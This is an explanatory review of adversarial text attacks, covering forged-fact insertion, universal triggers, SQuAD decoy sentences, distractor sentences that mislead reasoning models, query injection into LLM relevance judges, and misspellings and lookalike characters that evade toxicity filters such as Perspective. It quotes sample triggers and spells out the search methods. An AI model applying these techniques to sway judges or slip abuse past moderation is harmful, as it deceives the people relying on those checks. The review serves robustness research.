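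Where they could, they used a true fact. An entry on *Hot Issue*, a record by the South Korean band Big Bang, named the band's label, YG Entertainment. They searched the web for the label's name together with phrases from the Company list, and found on Wikipedia that it was "an entertainment company founded in 1996 in Seoul, South Korea". This clause contains three phrases from the list: "entertainment", "company" and "founded". Inserting it after the label's name changed the answer from 99.9% Album to 94.0% Company. The clause is true and grammatical, and such asides are common in reference works, so the only odd thing about it is that it gives a firm's history in an entry about a record.

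When no suitable fact existed, Liang and colleagues made one up, which they call a forged fact. To an entry on the APM 20 Lionceau, a French two-seat aircraft, they added the sentence "Lionceau has appeared in an American romantic movie directed by Cameron Crowe." Four phrases in it came from the Film list, and the model's classification changed from Means of Transportation, with 99.9% confidence, to Film, with 90.2%. They built such sentences from real things, such as an actual director, and rejected any that a reader could disprove by searching the internet. A reader could easily look up Crowe's films, but would have to watch them all to prove that the aircraft appears in none of them.

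### Misspelling, removal and combinations

Liang and colleagues misspelled hot sample phrases by using common spelling mistakes from a published collection and by swapping characters for similar-looking ones, such as the letter "l" for the digit "1". In an entry on the 1939 comedy *Maisie*, changing one "film" to "flim" moved the model from 99.6% Film to 99.0% Company. The entry still mentioned a shooting script and "the first of ten films", and ended with the title "Maisie (film)".

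They checked the misspelling against the gradients. A good change should raise the cost for the old label and lower it for the new one. Turning "film" into "flim" alters four numbers in the input: the 1 for "i" and the 1 for "l" each become 0, and two zeros become 1. Multiplying each change by its gradient and adding up gives

$$\Delta J_{\text{Film}} \approx 0.019 + 0.007 + 0.015 + 0.032 = 0.073$$

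$$\Delta J_{\text{Company}} \approx -4.62 - 1.72 - 3.51 - 7.62 \approx -17.5$$

All eight terms have the right sign, but their sizes mean much less, because gradients only describe small changes and a jump from 0 to 1 is the largest change that a letter's row allows.

Removing words was the least effective method. For example, deleting "British" from the television entry left its label as Film with 60.5% confidence, and removing more important words often damaged the text's meaning.

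Liang and colleagues needed all three kinds of change to make a model misclassify an entry on the Old Harbor Reservation Parkways in Boston. They removed an influential phrase, probably "historic", changed "Castle" to "Cast1e", and inserted the forged fact "Some exhibitions of Navy aircrafts were held here." On its own, the removal lowered the model's confidence in Building by 27.3 points, the insertion by 17.5 and the misspelling by 10.1, and none of them changed the label. Together, they led the model to give 95.7% to Means of Transportation, leaving at most 4.3% for Building, whereas 28.8% would have remained if the effects had simply added up. The example is less impressive than it looks, because the entry describes three roads, and a person choosing between buildings and transport might have hesitated over the original too. A careful reader would also notice the incorrect plural "aircrafts".

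Liang and colleagues repeated the attack on a word-level model they trained on film reviews, product reviews, and passages labelled objective or subjective.

| Text | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for the film *Spider-Man* | "last summer" became "last boring summer" | 97.8% Positive | 90.2% Negative |
| Complaint about an iPod | added "who might think the design is awesome and amazing" | 99.7% Negative | 87.3% Positive |
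| Praise for a music player | "different from" became "not" | 83.9% Positive | 92.0% Negative |
| List of political aims | removed a phrase containing "promotion" | 87.8% Objective | 69.3% Subjective |

The insertions in the film and iPod reviews are clever because the new opinion words do not express the reviewer's view of the product. "Boring" describes the previous summer, and the people who "might think the design is awesome" are more casual listeners. A person who follows the grammar would still call the *Spider-Man* review favourable and the iPod review critical. The model evidently did not take into account what the opinion words described or whose opinion they expressed.

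### Twenty-six altered entries and 23 readers

For the main test, Liang and colleagues took one entry about a means of transportation and altered it 13 times, once towards each of the other classes. They then altered one entry from each of those 13 classes towards a single wrong label. The model gave all 26 altered entries the wrong label, with an average confidence of 84.7%, against 98.1% in the right label beforehand. On average, an altered entry had 2.5 inserted phrases, 1.0 misspellings and 0.6 removals.

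Getting the model to move one entry to every possible class took about 3.5 insertions per version, compared with 1.5 for moving 13 entries to one class each. Six of the 26 versions needed only insertions. One changed label after a single removal, but the model's confidence in that entry's original label had been only 84.6%.

Liang and colleagues then gave 23 students 20 texts each, half of them altered, without saying which. The students sorted the texts into the 14 classes and marked any place they thought someone had altered. They classified 94.2% of the original texts correctly and 94.8% of the altered ones, a difference of one or two answers in 230. They marked 240 places, of which 12 were real alterations. The texts contained 594 alterations, counted once for each reader, so the students found 2% of them.

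The classification result is good evidence that the attack didn't change the entries' correct labels. A topic is usually obvious from an entry's first sentence, and the attack left most of that sentence alone. The detection result is harder to interpret. The students made about ten wrong marks each, so they suspected plenty of unaltered text. The original entries also read oddly in places, since they end with their own titles and some break off mid-sentence. These oddities would have hidden some of the alterations.

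The students also had no special knowledge of the subjects. Someone who has never heard of the Lionceau has no reason to doubt that it appeared in a film, while a pilot who flies one might. The test measured whether an alteration looks wrong to someone unfamiliar with the subject, which is reasonable for spam but weak for an encyclopedia. The students worked only with the 14 topic classes, so nobody checked the altered reviews.

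The 26 successes come from only 14 original entries, and a person worked on each alteration for about 15 minutes. At that pace, 1,000 altered texts would take 250 hours. Liang and colleagues do not say whether they abandoned any attempts, so 26 out of 26 cannot be compared with the success rates of automatic methods. Samanta and Mehta's attack, from the same year, needed no human writer but produced much clumsier text.

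Having a human writer probably explains much of the fluency of Liang and colleagues' texts. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) asked people to fool a classifier by replacing words, and their texts had fewer grammatical errors than those of most automatic attacks. Later researchers did not always credit Liang and colleagues with fluency. In *T3*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2019) described Liang and colleagues' output as an almost random stream of characters. That description fits the motorcycle entry with letters in place of its spaces, which Liang and colleagues printed to show why they had rejected the method used to attack image classifiers.

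### Keeping the label is not keeping the meaning

Liang and colleagues wanted their texts to be "utility-preserving", by which they meant that the meaning should stay the same and people should still classify the text correctly. The study with students tested only the classification, not whether the meaning had changed.

A label is such a short summary that texts with quite different meanings share it. If people choose a label from what a text means, any alteration that keeps the whole meaning also keeps the label, but an alteration can keep the label and still change the meaning. With the added sentence, the Lionceau entry still describes an aircraft, and every reader would file it under transport, but it now contains a false statement, so its meaning has changed. The statement added to the *Hot Issue* entry is true, which does less damage, but it also changes the content. Watermarkers'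 empty phrases were meant to add nothing, whereas a forged fact adds a claim. Liang and colleagues defend inserting forged facts on the ground that it leaves the text's "primary semantics" alone, which in practice means the topic.

When the label is a topic, an attacker can add more text without changing the human label than when it is an opinion. Almost any sentence about the Lionceau is compatible with its being an aircraft, but Liang and colleagues could insert "awesome and amazing" into a complaint only by attributing the praise to someone else. In a short review, or with the words placed carelessly, the same addition would change the human label as well as the model's.

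The researchers who automated phrase insertion had to deal with this directly. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for one short phrase, which they call a trigger, that would work in front of any text. If $t_{adv}$ is the trigger, $t$ a text from the collection $\mathcal{T}$, $\tilde{y}$ the label the attacker wants and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss for that label, the search is for

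$$\arg\min_{t_{adv}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\big[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, f(t_{adv}; t))\big]$$

The search starts from a phrase such as "the the the". For each position, it uses the average gradient over a batch of texts to estimate which word from the vocabulary would reduce the loss most. It then makes the replacement and repeats. For sentiment classification, Wallace and colleagues banned every word on a published list of opinion words, because otherwise the search would return triggers they call "degenerate", such as "amazing" in front of a negative review.

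*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), a later study of the same method, includes triggers that this ban would exclude. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) kept the ban in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* and tried to make the phrases sound more like English. They had a text generator write the trigger and searched for inputs to the generator, staying close to the starting input so that the output remained readable. All three studies used short film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, but with different classifiers.

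| Phrase placed in front | Reviews | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zoning tapping fiennes | positive | 86.2% | 29.1% | Wallace and colleagues |
| comedy comedy blutarsky | negative | 86.6% | 23.6% | Wallace and colleagues |
| sucks lifeless lifeless | positive | 91.0% | 8.6% | *Universal Adversarial Triggers* |
| vividly thought-provoking captivating | negative | 89.3% | 9.3% | *Universal Adversarial Triggers* |
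| combined energy efficiency | negative | 82.6% | 20.0% | Song and colleagues |

Phrases made of opinion words have the largest effect but are the weakest evidence of a fault in the classifier. A person who reads a one-sentence review that opens with "sucks lifeless lifeless" may well decide that the writer disliked the film, or that two people wrote it. "Zoning tapping fiennes" contains no opinion, so a classifier is wrong to change its answer because of it, but nobody would mistake the phrase for part of a review. Song and colleagues found that the words in this phrase appeared 14 times on average in the training data, against 6,700 for the words in ordinary reviews, so a simple frequency filter could catch them.

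Crowd workers judged 44% of the texts containing Song and colleagues' phrases to be natural, compared with 23% of texts containing triggers made by Wallace and colleagues' method and 83% of unaltered texts. Song and colleagues did not ask the workers what sentiment the altered texts expressed, so the ban on opinion words is the only safeguard against a phrase changing a text's correct label.

Wang and colleagues' attack puts a new sentence in front of a Yelp review, usually a distorted copy of a sentence already in the review. Adding "I kept expecting to see chickens and chickens walking around" to the start of a furious restaurant review changed the model's rating from most negative to most positive. The attack made the language model BERT give the intended rating 99% of the time. Human accuracy on the reviews fell from 95% to 82%. Wang and colleagues describe people as barely affected,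 and attribute the drop partly to noise in combining people's answers and partly to the extra length. But the 13-point drop contrasts with the students' steady 94%, and suggests that an added sentence can confuse people about an opinion more easily than about a topic.

### When one word reverses the label

In fact checking, adding a single word to a claim can reverse the correct label, which states whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does not settle it. In *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020) searched for triggers, single words that cause a fact-checking model to misclassify the claims they are added to. On claims that the evidence supported, the model's F1 score, for which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.938 to an average of 0.060 over the ten best triggers.

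Many of the strongest triggers were words such as "nothing", "nobody" and "nowhere". Negations made up 8 of the 18 triggers that Atanasova and colleagues examined. A supported claim is no longer supported once "none" is put in front of it, so a model is correct to label it "refuted".

They then changed the search to also reward triggers that kept the claim's meaning close to the original, as measured by a second model. Only one of the 18 strongest triggers was now a negation, and the F1 score on supported claims fell only to 0.702. Much of the original attack's success therefore probably came from changing the correct answer. The remaining drop is better evidence of a real weakness, though an automatic similarity score only approximates people's judgment of whether the meaning changed.

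The same doubt applies to a result from Wallace and colleagues, who put one word in front of the second sentence in SNLI examples. When the word was "nobody", one model classified 99.43% of the sentences that originally followed from the first as contradictions. Some of those classifications may be correct, since "nobody" can turn a true statement into a false one. But "championship", which negates nothing, also cut the accuracy of all three models they tested to below 1% on the same sentences, so the models had a serious fault as well.

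Atanasova and colleagues also tried to replace the human writer by training the language model GPT-2 to write a new claim from a piece of evidence and a few trigger words. Given the evidence that Uganda is in the African Great Lakes region and triggers that included "against", it produced "Uganda is against the African Great Lakes region." Most of the claims were coherent, but when the researchers checked by hand whether they had the intended labels, the F1 score was only about 0.6.

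Current language models can do the writing that took Liang and colleagues 15 minutes. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) prompts a model to work an unrelated sentence into a text so that it blends in and leaves the main ideas unchanged. The model may reword the sentence and put it anywhere. This method resembles the one used to add the Lionceau's film role, but without the search for influential phrases.

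Phrase insertion can also fool the language models that search companies and researchers use to judge whether a passage is relevant to a query. The attacker needs no gradients to find the influential phrases, because they are in the query. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) found that inserting queries into passages of random words made language models mislabel more of them as relevant.

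Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, tested two models on real passages. Inserting the query in English raised the rate of false "relevant" labels from 22% to 27% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 26% to 38% for Qwen3-32B. A filter that uses a language model to remove injected text worked well against inserted commands but generally left inserted queries in place. When they told the filter to look for queries, it removed nearly all the exact copies but missed some reworded ones. They took the correct labels from people who had judged the unaltered passages, and they leave open whether inserted text would sway human judges too.

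## Adding sentences to questions and passages, from 2017 to reasoning models

Liang and colleagues inserted phrases to change the label a text received. A system that answers questions by copying text from a passage gives an attacker more options, because it can copy text the attacker added. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added one sentence to the end of Wikipedia passages from SQuAD without changing the question or the rest of the passage.

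In one passage, John Elway wins Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in that game. BiDAF, one of the best systems of the time, answered Elway. After Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", it answered Jeff Dean.

### How to build a decoy

Their main method, AddSent, has four steps. Jia and Liang illustrate it with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

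1. Alter the question. Replace nouns and adjectives with their opposites from a dictionary, and names and numbers with the word of the same kind that has the nearest word vector. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. Invent an answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang drew up 26 types and gave each a fixed fake answer, which here is "Central Park". For people it is usually "Jeff Dean".
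3. Turn both into a statement, using about 50 hand-written grammar rules. The result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have people correct it. Five crowd workers each edit the sentence separately, and three others throw out any version that is still ungrammatical or that really answers the question.

The attack then tries the surviving versions on the target model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. This black-box attack needs at most five queries per question. A variant called AddOneSent picks one surviving version at random and needs no access to the model.

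AddAny adds text that need not be grammatical. It starts from ten random common words and goes through them in random order. At each position it tries 20 other common words and every word of the question, and keeps whichever most lowers the model's expected score, calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. If three passes are not enough, the search adds four more random starting strings. The search can take thousands of queries per question and produces gibberish full of words from the question. AddCommon runs the same search but tries only common words.

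### Keeping the answer while changing the passage

Jia and Liang considered rewording the passage, but most edits to a sentence change its meaning, and automatic paraphrasing was too unreliable. They instead added a sentence and required only that it be "compatible" with the correct answer, meaning that it must not contradict that answer.

The added sentence changes the meaning of the television passage by making a false claim about Central Park. The correct answer stays the same because the question is about ABC and the added sentence is about NBC. Without the first step, which replaces ABC with NBC, the sentence would attribute ABC's domestic distribution to a division of Central Park, and the passage would give two conflicting answers. AddSent therefore leaves the passage unchanged when it finds no word to replace.

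Jia and Liang contrast this with attacks on image classifiers, in which the classifier treats two pictures as different even though they look the same to a person. They call that fault oversensitivity. A question-answering system has the opposite fault, "overstability", if it treats "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" as nearly the same statement. A year later, input reduction exposed a similar fault by deleting words instead of adding them.

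### Sixteen systems and some crowd workers

Jia and Liang developed the attacks using four systems, then ran AddSent and AddOneSent on twelve more. The table gives average F1 scores on 1,000 questions.

| Added text | Four main systems | All sixteen systems | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 75.7 | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| AddOneSent | 43.4 | 46.6 | 89.2 |
| AddSent | 31.3 | 36.4 | 79.5 |
| AddCommon | 46.1 | | |
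| AddAny | 6.7 | | |

The 13-point fall for people under AddSent comes largely from the way AddSent picks its sentences. For each question, three workers answered each version of the passage, and AddSent counted only the version with the worst answer. With up to five groups answering, one will sometimes get the question wrong for reasons unrelated to the added sentence. Under AddOneSent, which has no such selection and so gives a fairer comparison, people lost 3.4 points and the sixteen systems lost nearly 29.

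When the four main systems failed under AddSent, 96.6% of their wrong answers came from the added sentence, compared with 27.3% of people's wrong answers.

Jia and Liang also read 100 of the added sentences that had fooled BiDAF. One still contradicted the correct answer, because AddSent had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". Seven had small grammatical errors, as in "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters." The sentences are nearly all grammatical, but people had to correct them first. The AddAny strings are ungrammatical. Jia and Liang found no contradictions in 100 of them but did not show them to crowd workers, because the search needs too many queries to run against people. They could still have shown people the strings that had already fooled a model.

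AddAny's strings were also much more specific to their target. Strings built against one system cut its score to 7.6 but left the other three between 54 and 61. AddSent's sentences worked nearly as well on systems they were not chosen for, so they probably exploit a tendency the systems share, part of which is matching words. The systems did better against these sentences when a run of words from the question also appeared in the original passage, and when the question was short. A decoy made by changing one word of a short question may have almost no words in common with it, while one made from a long question still shares many.

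Jia and Liang trained BiDAF on passages with uncorrected AddSent sentences, which raised its score under AddSent from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they changed the list of fake answers, so that "Jeff Dean" became "Charles Babbage", and put the added sentence first in the passage instead of last, the retrained system scored 39.2, hardly better than the original's 34.3. It had probably learned to ignore last sentences and a few particular names. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) reports that training BERT on small gradient-based perturbations improved its scores in general but gave it little extra protection against AddSent.

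### The sentence that does not belong

One objection is that the added sentence does not fit its passage. For example, a paragraph about Peyton Manning and John Elway ends with Jeff Dean's jersey number in a contest that does not exist. Each sentence is grammatical, but the passage no longer reads like something a person would write. Jia and Liang put the added sentence at the end because readers expect the first sentence to announce the topic, and a sentence in the middle might separate a pronoun from the name it refers to. However, a model can easily learn to ignore a decoy that always comes last.

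*Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) describes two later methods for writing distractors. One is a more varied version of AddSent, which makes it harder for models to learn superficial clues. The other writes longer distractors that are closer to those in real reading exams.

How much the objection matters depends on the attack's purpose. The attack would fail as a way to slip a false answer into an encyclopedia, because an editor would delete the sentence. It works better as a test of understanding, because a system that can't tell Champ Bowl XXXIV from Super Bowl XXXIII has a fault whether or not the sentence belongs in the passage.

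### One phrase for every passage

AddAny has to search afresh for each question. Wallace and colleagues searched once for a trigger that would work on any text, such as "zoning tapping fiennes". For each position $i$ in the phrase, their search looks for the vocabulary word whose vector $e'$ makes this product smallest:

$$(e' - e_i)^{\top}\, \nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}$$

Here $e_i$ is the vector of the word now in that position, and $\nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}$ is the average gradient of the loss. Computing the product for the whole vocabulary takes less computation than running the model once. The product gives only a rough estimate of a swap's effect, so the search tests the most promising words on the model itself. The search also keeps several versions of the phrase at a time.

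To attack question-answering models, Wallace and colleagues chose a wrong answer in advance and searched only for the words around it. They put the resulting phrase in front of every SQuAD passage with a question of the targeted type and counted how often BiDAF gave exactly the chosen answer. They then swapped in a different answer without changing the surrounding words.

| Question | Chosen answer | BiDAF gave it | Replacement | BiDAF gave it |
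|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | donald trump | 48.3% | jeff dean | 40.8% |
| When | january 2014 | 44.0% | april 2015 | 45.3% |
| Where | new york | 46.7% | los angeles | 49.2% |
| Why | to kill american people | 31.6% | bomb in the classroom | 44.5% |

The attack's success evidently depends mostly on the words around the chosen answer. BiDAF selected answers of the right type in familiar contexts, and the topic of the question had little effect. When Wallace and colleagues cut each question down to its question word, the attack succeeded on every "who", "when" and "where" question and on 96% of the "why" questions. Some phrases also worked on models that had not been used to find them. The string "why how because to kill american people" made a different model give the chosen answer on 72.9% of "why" questions.

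These phrases read as nonsense because the search picks whichever words lower the loss, one position at a time, without rewarding readability. Some of the words reflect patterns in the datasets. In SQuAD passages, "because" is the word most strongly associated with answers to "why" questions. In SNLI, "nobody" has the strongest statistical association with the label "contradiction".

Wallace and colleagues tested this explanation. They skipped the search and put "no", "tv" or "naked", words that SNLI's statistics tie to contradictions, in front of second sentences that followed from the first. One model's accuracy on these sentences fell to between 1.45% and 3.77%. So the triggers partly reflect accidental patterns in the training data. The evidence is less clear on SQuAD, where phrases built from its statistics alone worked only slightly better than inserting the bare answer.

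Wallace and colleagues did not test whether their phrases mislead people. Almost everyone would notice a string of stray words containing "new york", but hardly anyone would take "new york" from it as the answer to an unrelated question. Longer phrases work better but are easier to notice. On positive film reviews, one added word cut the classifier's accuracy to 46%, and ten cut it to 13%. Wallace and colleagues ended by asking for grammatical triggers that work anywhere in a text.

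### An extra fact in an arithmetic problem

Large language models write their answers instead of copying them from a passage, so an added sentence can't simply supply a wrong answer to copy, but it can still cause a mistake in the calculation. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 school arithmetic problems, just before the question. They filled in templates such as "The shoe size of [ROLE] is [NUMBER]" to make 58,052 altered problems, and tested a sample of 4,000.

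They checked by hand that every added sentence was acceptable English and left the answer unchanged, but "acceptable" was a low standard. One problem states that Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and asks for Jessica's age. The added sentence is "Twenty years ago, the age of Claire's father is 3 times of Jessica's age." The tense is muddled, and the sentence makes Claire's father 12 when Jessica was 4, so he was 14 when Claire was born. The answer is still 24, but a careful reader might pause over the father's age.

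Shi and colleagues mainly tested Codex, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT. With chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model sees a worked example and writes out its own steps, Codex solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. It solved every altered version of only 6% of the original problems. In one problem, a bar of soap costs $8 and lasts two months, and the question is how much Maria will spend on soap in a year. With an added sentence about her neighbour buying shampoo every 10 months, Codex answered $96 instead of $48. When prompted to split the problem into parts, it mistook the 10 months for how long the soap lasts and answered $960.

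The 95% starting accuracy is somewhat inflated, because Shi and colleagues chose problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved. Some of the fall might have happened with any change of wording. But general sensitivity to wording does not explain why the kind of sentence mattered. Chain-of-thought accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence was on the problem's topic and 80.7% when it was off topic. Mentioning a character from the problem also did more harm than mentioning someone new. The sentences that fit the text best were therefore the most effective, which makes such attacks harder to catch by looking for sentences that don't belong.

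Telling Codex that it could ignore irrelevant information raised its accuracy to 77.8%, and taking the most common of 20 sampled answers raised it to 88.1%. At least one of the 20 answers was correct for 99.7% of problems, so the added sentence usually made the correct calculation less likely but still possible.

Shi and colleagues did not test people on these problems, but they cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information made some children, and even some adults, significantly worse at solving problems. In a French study from 1980, summarised in *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), 78% of first- and second-graders answered "How old is the captain?" by calculating with numbers that had nothing to do with age, for example by adding 26 and 10. That problem has no answer, so it tests something slightly different, but it gives reason to doubt that people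 always ignore irrelevant numbers.

### Cats and reasoning models

By 2025, the strongest systems were reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for sentences that would mislead these models on any mathematics problem, much as Wallace and colleagues had looked for phrases that worked on any passage. Reasoning models are slow and expensive to query, so the team searched on a weaker model, DeepSeek V3, and transferred the sentences they found to the reasoning model DeepSeek R1.

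In the search, GPT-4o adds words before or after a problem, V3 answers it, and a third model judges the answer. If the answer is right, GPT-4o tries again, up to 20 times. The search started with 1,618 problems that V3 had solved and made V3 fail on 574 of them. R1 also failed on 114 of those altered problems. Rajeev and colleagues checked the R1 cases by hand and found that only 60% of the altered problems still meant the same as the original. R1's answer was actually wrong in about 80% of those, so roughly half of the 114 successes were genuine.

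From these they picked three sentences that have nothing to do with any particular problem:

- "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments."
- "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives."
- "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

All three triggers are ordinary English, as Wallace and colleagues had asked for when they called for grammatical triggers. Rajeev and colleagues added them to 225 new problems and report that R1's rate of wrong answers tripled, from 1.5% to 4.5%. The rate for a smaller model trained on R1's outputs nearly tripled, to 8%.

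The tripling is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the 4.5% counts a problem as failed if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer, which gives R1 three chances to fail. If the chance of an error in a single run is 1.5% and errors are independent, three runs without any added sentence would produce at least one error about 4.4% of the time. Errors cluster on hard problems, so the true figure is probably lower. Individually, the three sentences multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0. If those results follow the order of the list, the cat sentence had no effect on R1 and raised the smaller model's errors by about a quarter, although according to the paper's abstract it more than doubled them.

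The question about 175 differs from the other insertions because it hints at an answer. R1 had correctly answered 61 to a problem asking for the length of a triangle's side. With the hint, it ran into contradictions, wrote that the problem "suggests the answer could be around 175", and answered 175. It also used seven times as many tokens, the words and word fragments in which models read and write. Rajeev and colleagues assume that people told to solve the problem would ignore all three inserted sentences, but they did not test this. Most adults would surely ignore the one about cats, but a student stuck on the triangle problem might take an examiner's hint seriously.

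Longer answers may be the greater harm in practice. When a sentence was added to the problem, 16.2% of responses from R1 and 9.9% from OpenAI's o1 were more than twice as long as the responses to the original problems. Response lengths also vary from run to run, so the added sentences probably did not cause all of the increase.

### Measurements on newer models

Tests since 2025 mostly confirm that irrelevant facts hurt models' performance more when they look relevant. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025), Yang, Huang and colleagues built problems from diagrams of the reasoning steps so that they could control which distracting steps they added. The distractors impaired both the models' choice of steps and their arithmetic, and training on strong distractors made models more robust. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), a set of school problems in Bangla, adding two irrelevant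 details related to the story cut the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20%.

*DAGGER* (2026), also on Bangla problems, compares ordinary models with reasoning models. When the problems contained distractors, ordinary models using chain-of-thought prompting lost up to 40.7 points, the largest drop being a small model's fall from 53.7% to 13.0%. Reasoning models lost 14.2 to 19.9 points and used about five times as many tokens. The most damaging additions were quantities belonging to someone other than the person in the question, much like AddSent's change of ABC to NBC.

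*Lost in the Noise* (2026) looks for the cause inside a small reasoning model by measuring its attention, the weight it gives to each earlier word. The model put far more attention on the irrelevant text when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This fits the idea that the irrelevant text misled the model, though a model that was already going wrong might also spread its attention over all the earlier words.

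Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, tests stronger models, though o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both date from 2025. Golsefid took 100 school math problems from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark on which, by Golsefid's account, a single clause that only seems relevant had earlier cut accuracy by up to 65%. Golsefid added irrelevant but plausible sentences in five increasing amounts and recorded the amount at which each model fell below 80% of its normal accuracy. GPT-4o mini fell below this threshold, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed above it. All four models fell below it when the additions were conflicting instructions instead of facts.

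Golsefid used language models to check the altered problems. One check required that the original problem still follow from the altered one. A problem that has only gained a sentence passes easily, so this check detects missing information but does not test whether the problem still reads naturally. A second check confirmed that the added sentences were irrelevant.

Nonsense phrases still work on some new designs. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) attacks models that do their intermediate reasoning in vectors instead of written words, and finds them highly sensitive to prefixes of only three tokens, optimised by a search with access to the model's internals. A separate language model, standing in for human readers as in Golsefid's tests, judged that between 0% and about 2% of the prefixes could change the correct answer, depending on the model and the set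 of problems, so the models' wrong answers are real errors.

The strongest attack on recent closed models uses fluent text that is misleading instead of irrelevant. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, trained one model in two roles, writing hints for mathematics problems and solving the problems despite the hints. If $\hat p(q)$ is the share of attempts that solve problem $q$ without a hint, and $\hat p(q,h)$ the share with hint $h$, the reward for writing the hint is

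$$\hat p(q) - \hat p(q,h)$$

A hint therefore gets the highest reward when it makes the model fail a problem it normally solves. These hints are typically half-true continuations of the mathematics. Hints written by a model with only 4 billion parameters lowered the accuracy of leading GPT and Gemini models by roughly 4 to 5 points. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues kept the original answers as correct because they reasoned that a hint leaves the underlying problem unchanged. The mathematics is unchanged, but a half-true hint could also mislead a person, and much more easily than a remark about cats.

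Training against such hints helped the small model with some distractions but not others. On a set of multiple-choice questions with added distractors, its accuracy loss fell from 9.39 to 4.91 points. On arithmetic problems with an irrelevant sentence, the kind Shi and colleagues introduced, it lost 2.96 points before training and 3.05 after.

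## Misspelling the important words, 2017 and 2018

Misspelling an important word can hide it from a model while leaving it readable to people, whereas deleting it removes it for both. In 2017 Liang and colleagues chose their misspellings by hand, for example changing "film" to "flim". By the end of 2018 three research groups had automated this process, and one of their programs had fooled large companies' public sentiment and toxicity services.

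### From "heart" to "herat"

Gao and colleagues illustrate the idea with the sentence "this film has a special place in my heart", which their attack changes so that it ends in "herat". A reader sees two neighbouring letters that have changed places. A word-level model has a vector for "heart" but none for "herat", so it uses the vector of the unknown-word token instead:

$$v_{\text{this}},\; v_{\text{film}},\; \ldots,\; v_{\text{my}},\; v_{\text{unknown}}$$

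Nothing in this input connects the last word with "heart". The size of the misspelling makes no difference either, because "Herat", "heaart" and "xqzt" all enter the network as the same vector. An attacker can therefore use whichever one a reader will most easily overlook. In an image, a change too small to see also changes the numbers only slightly, but here a change that a reader barely notices has the same effect on the numbers as replacing the whole word.

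The trick fails if the misspelling happens to be another word in the vocabulary. Many English words are only one or two letters apart, so this can happen, especially with short words. Of the 100 ways to replace one letter in "team", at least ten give a real word, including "beam", "term" and "tear". Even "herat" is slightly risky, since Herat is a city in Afghanistan, and a model trained on lower-case news text could easily have an entry for it. Gao and colleagues thought such accidents very unlikely, because there are about 8 billion possible strings of seven letters ($26^7$) and a vocabulary rarely holds more than 50,000 words. Their estimate treats a misspelling as a random string, although it is always close to an English word.

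### Insults with a dot in the middle

Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues gave the first well-known demonstration on a working service in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017). They took sample phrases from Perspective's demonstration website, altered the insults by hand and submitted the phrases again.

| Change to one word in the phrase | Toxicity score before | After |
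|---|---|---|
| idiot → idiiot | 84% | 20% |
| stupid → st.upid | 86% | 2% |
| stupid → stuipd | 89% | 17% |
| Screw → S c r e w | 79% | 17% |

The researchers also noticed that most misspelled or random words scored 34%, as would be expected if the model treated all unfamiliar words as the same word. A change that worked in one phrase usually worked in others, so an abuser could reuse a list of altered insults. Adding "not" had much less effect, and "you're not an idiot" still scored 73%. The model seems to have depended mainly on whether an insult was present, which would explain why hiding the insult worked so well. The evidence comes from nine phrases that the researchers altered by trial and error, and they found the system "somewhat robust" to random changes.

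Researchers at Aalto University in Finland tested seven hate-speech detectors in 2018. Their most powerful single attack was removing the spaces between words, according to *Hate speech detecting AIs are fools for "love"*, a report from the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology. This makes sense for word-level models, because a sentence without spaces is one long unknown word.

Google evidently dealt with the original examples. *All You Need is "Leet"* (Kahu and Ahuja, 2025) resubmitted the altered phrases of Hosseini and colleagues, and Perspective gave them high toxicity scores. Kahu and Ahuja then tried other changes, such as replacing Latin letters with identical-looking Cyrillic ones and inserting invisible zero-width spaces. Their best attack got 86.8% of hateful texts past detection. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, will close the service on December 31, 2026, according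 to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

### HotFlip lets the gradient pick the letter

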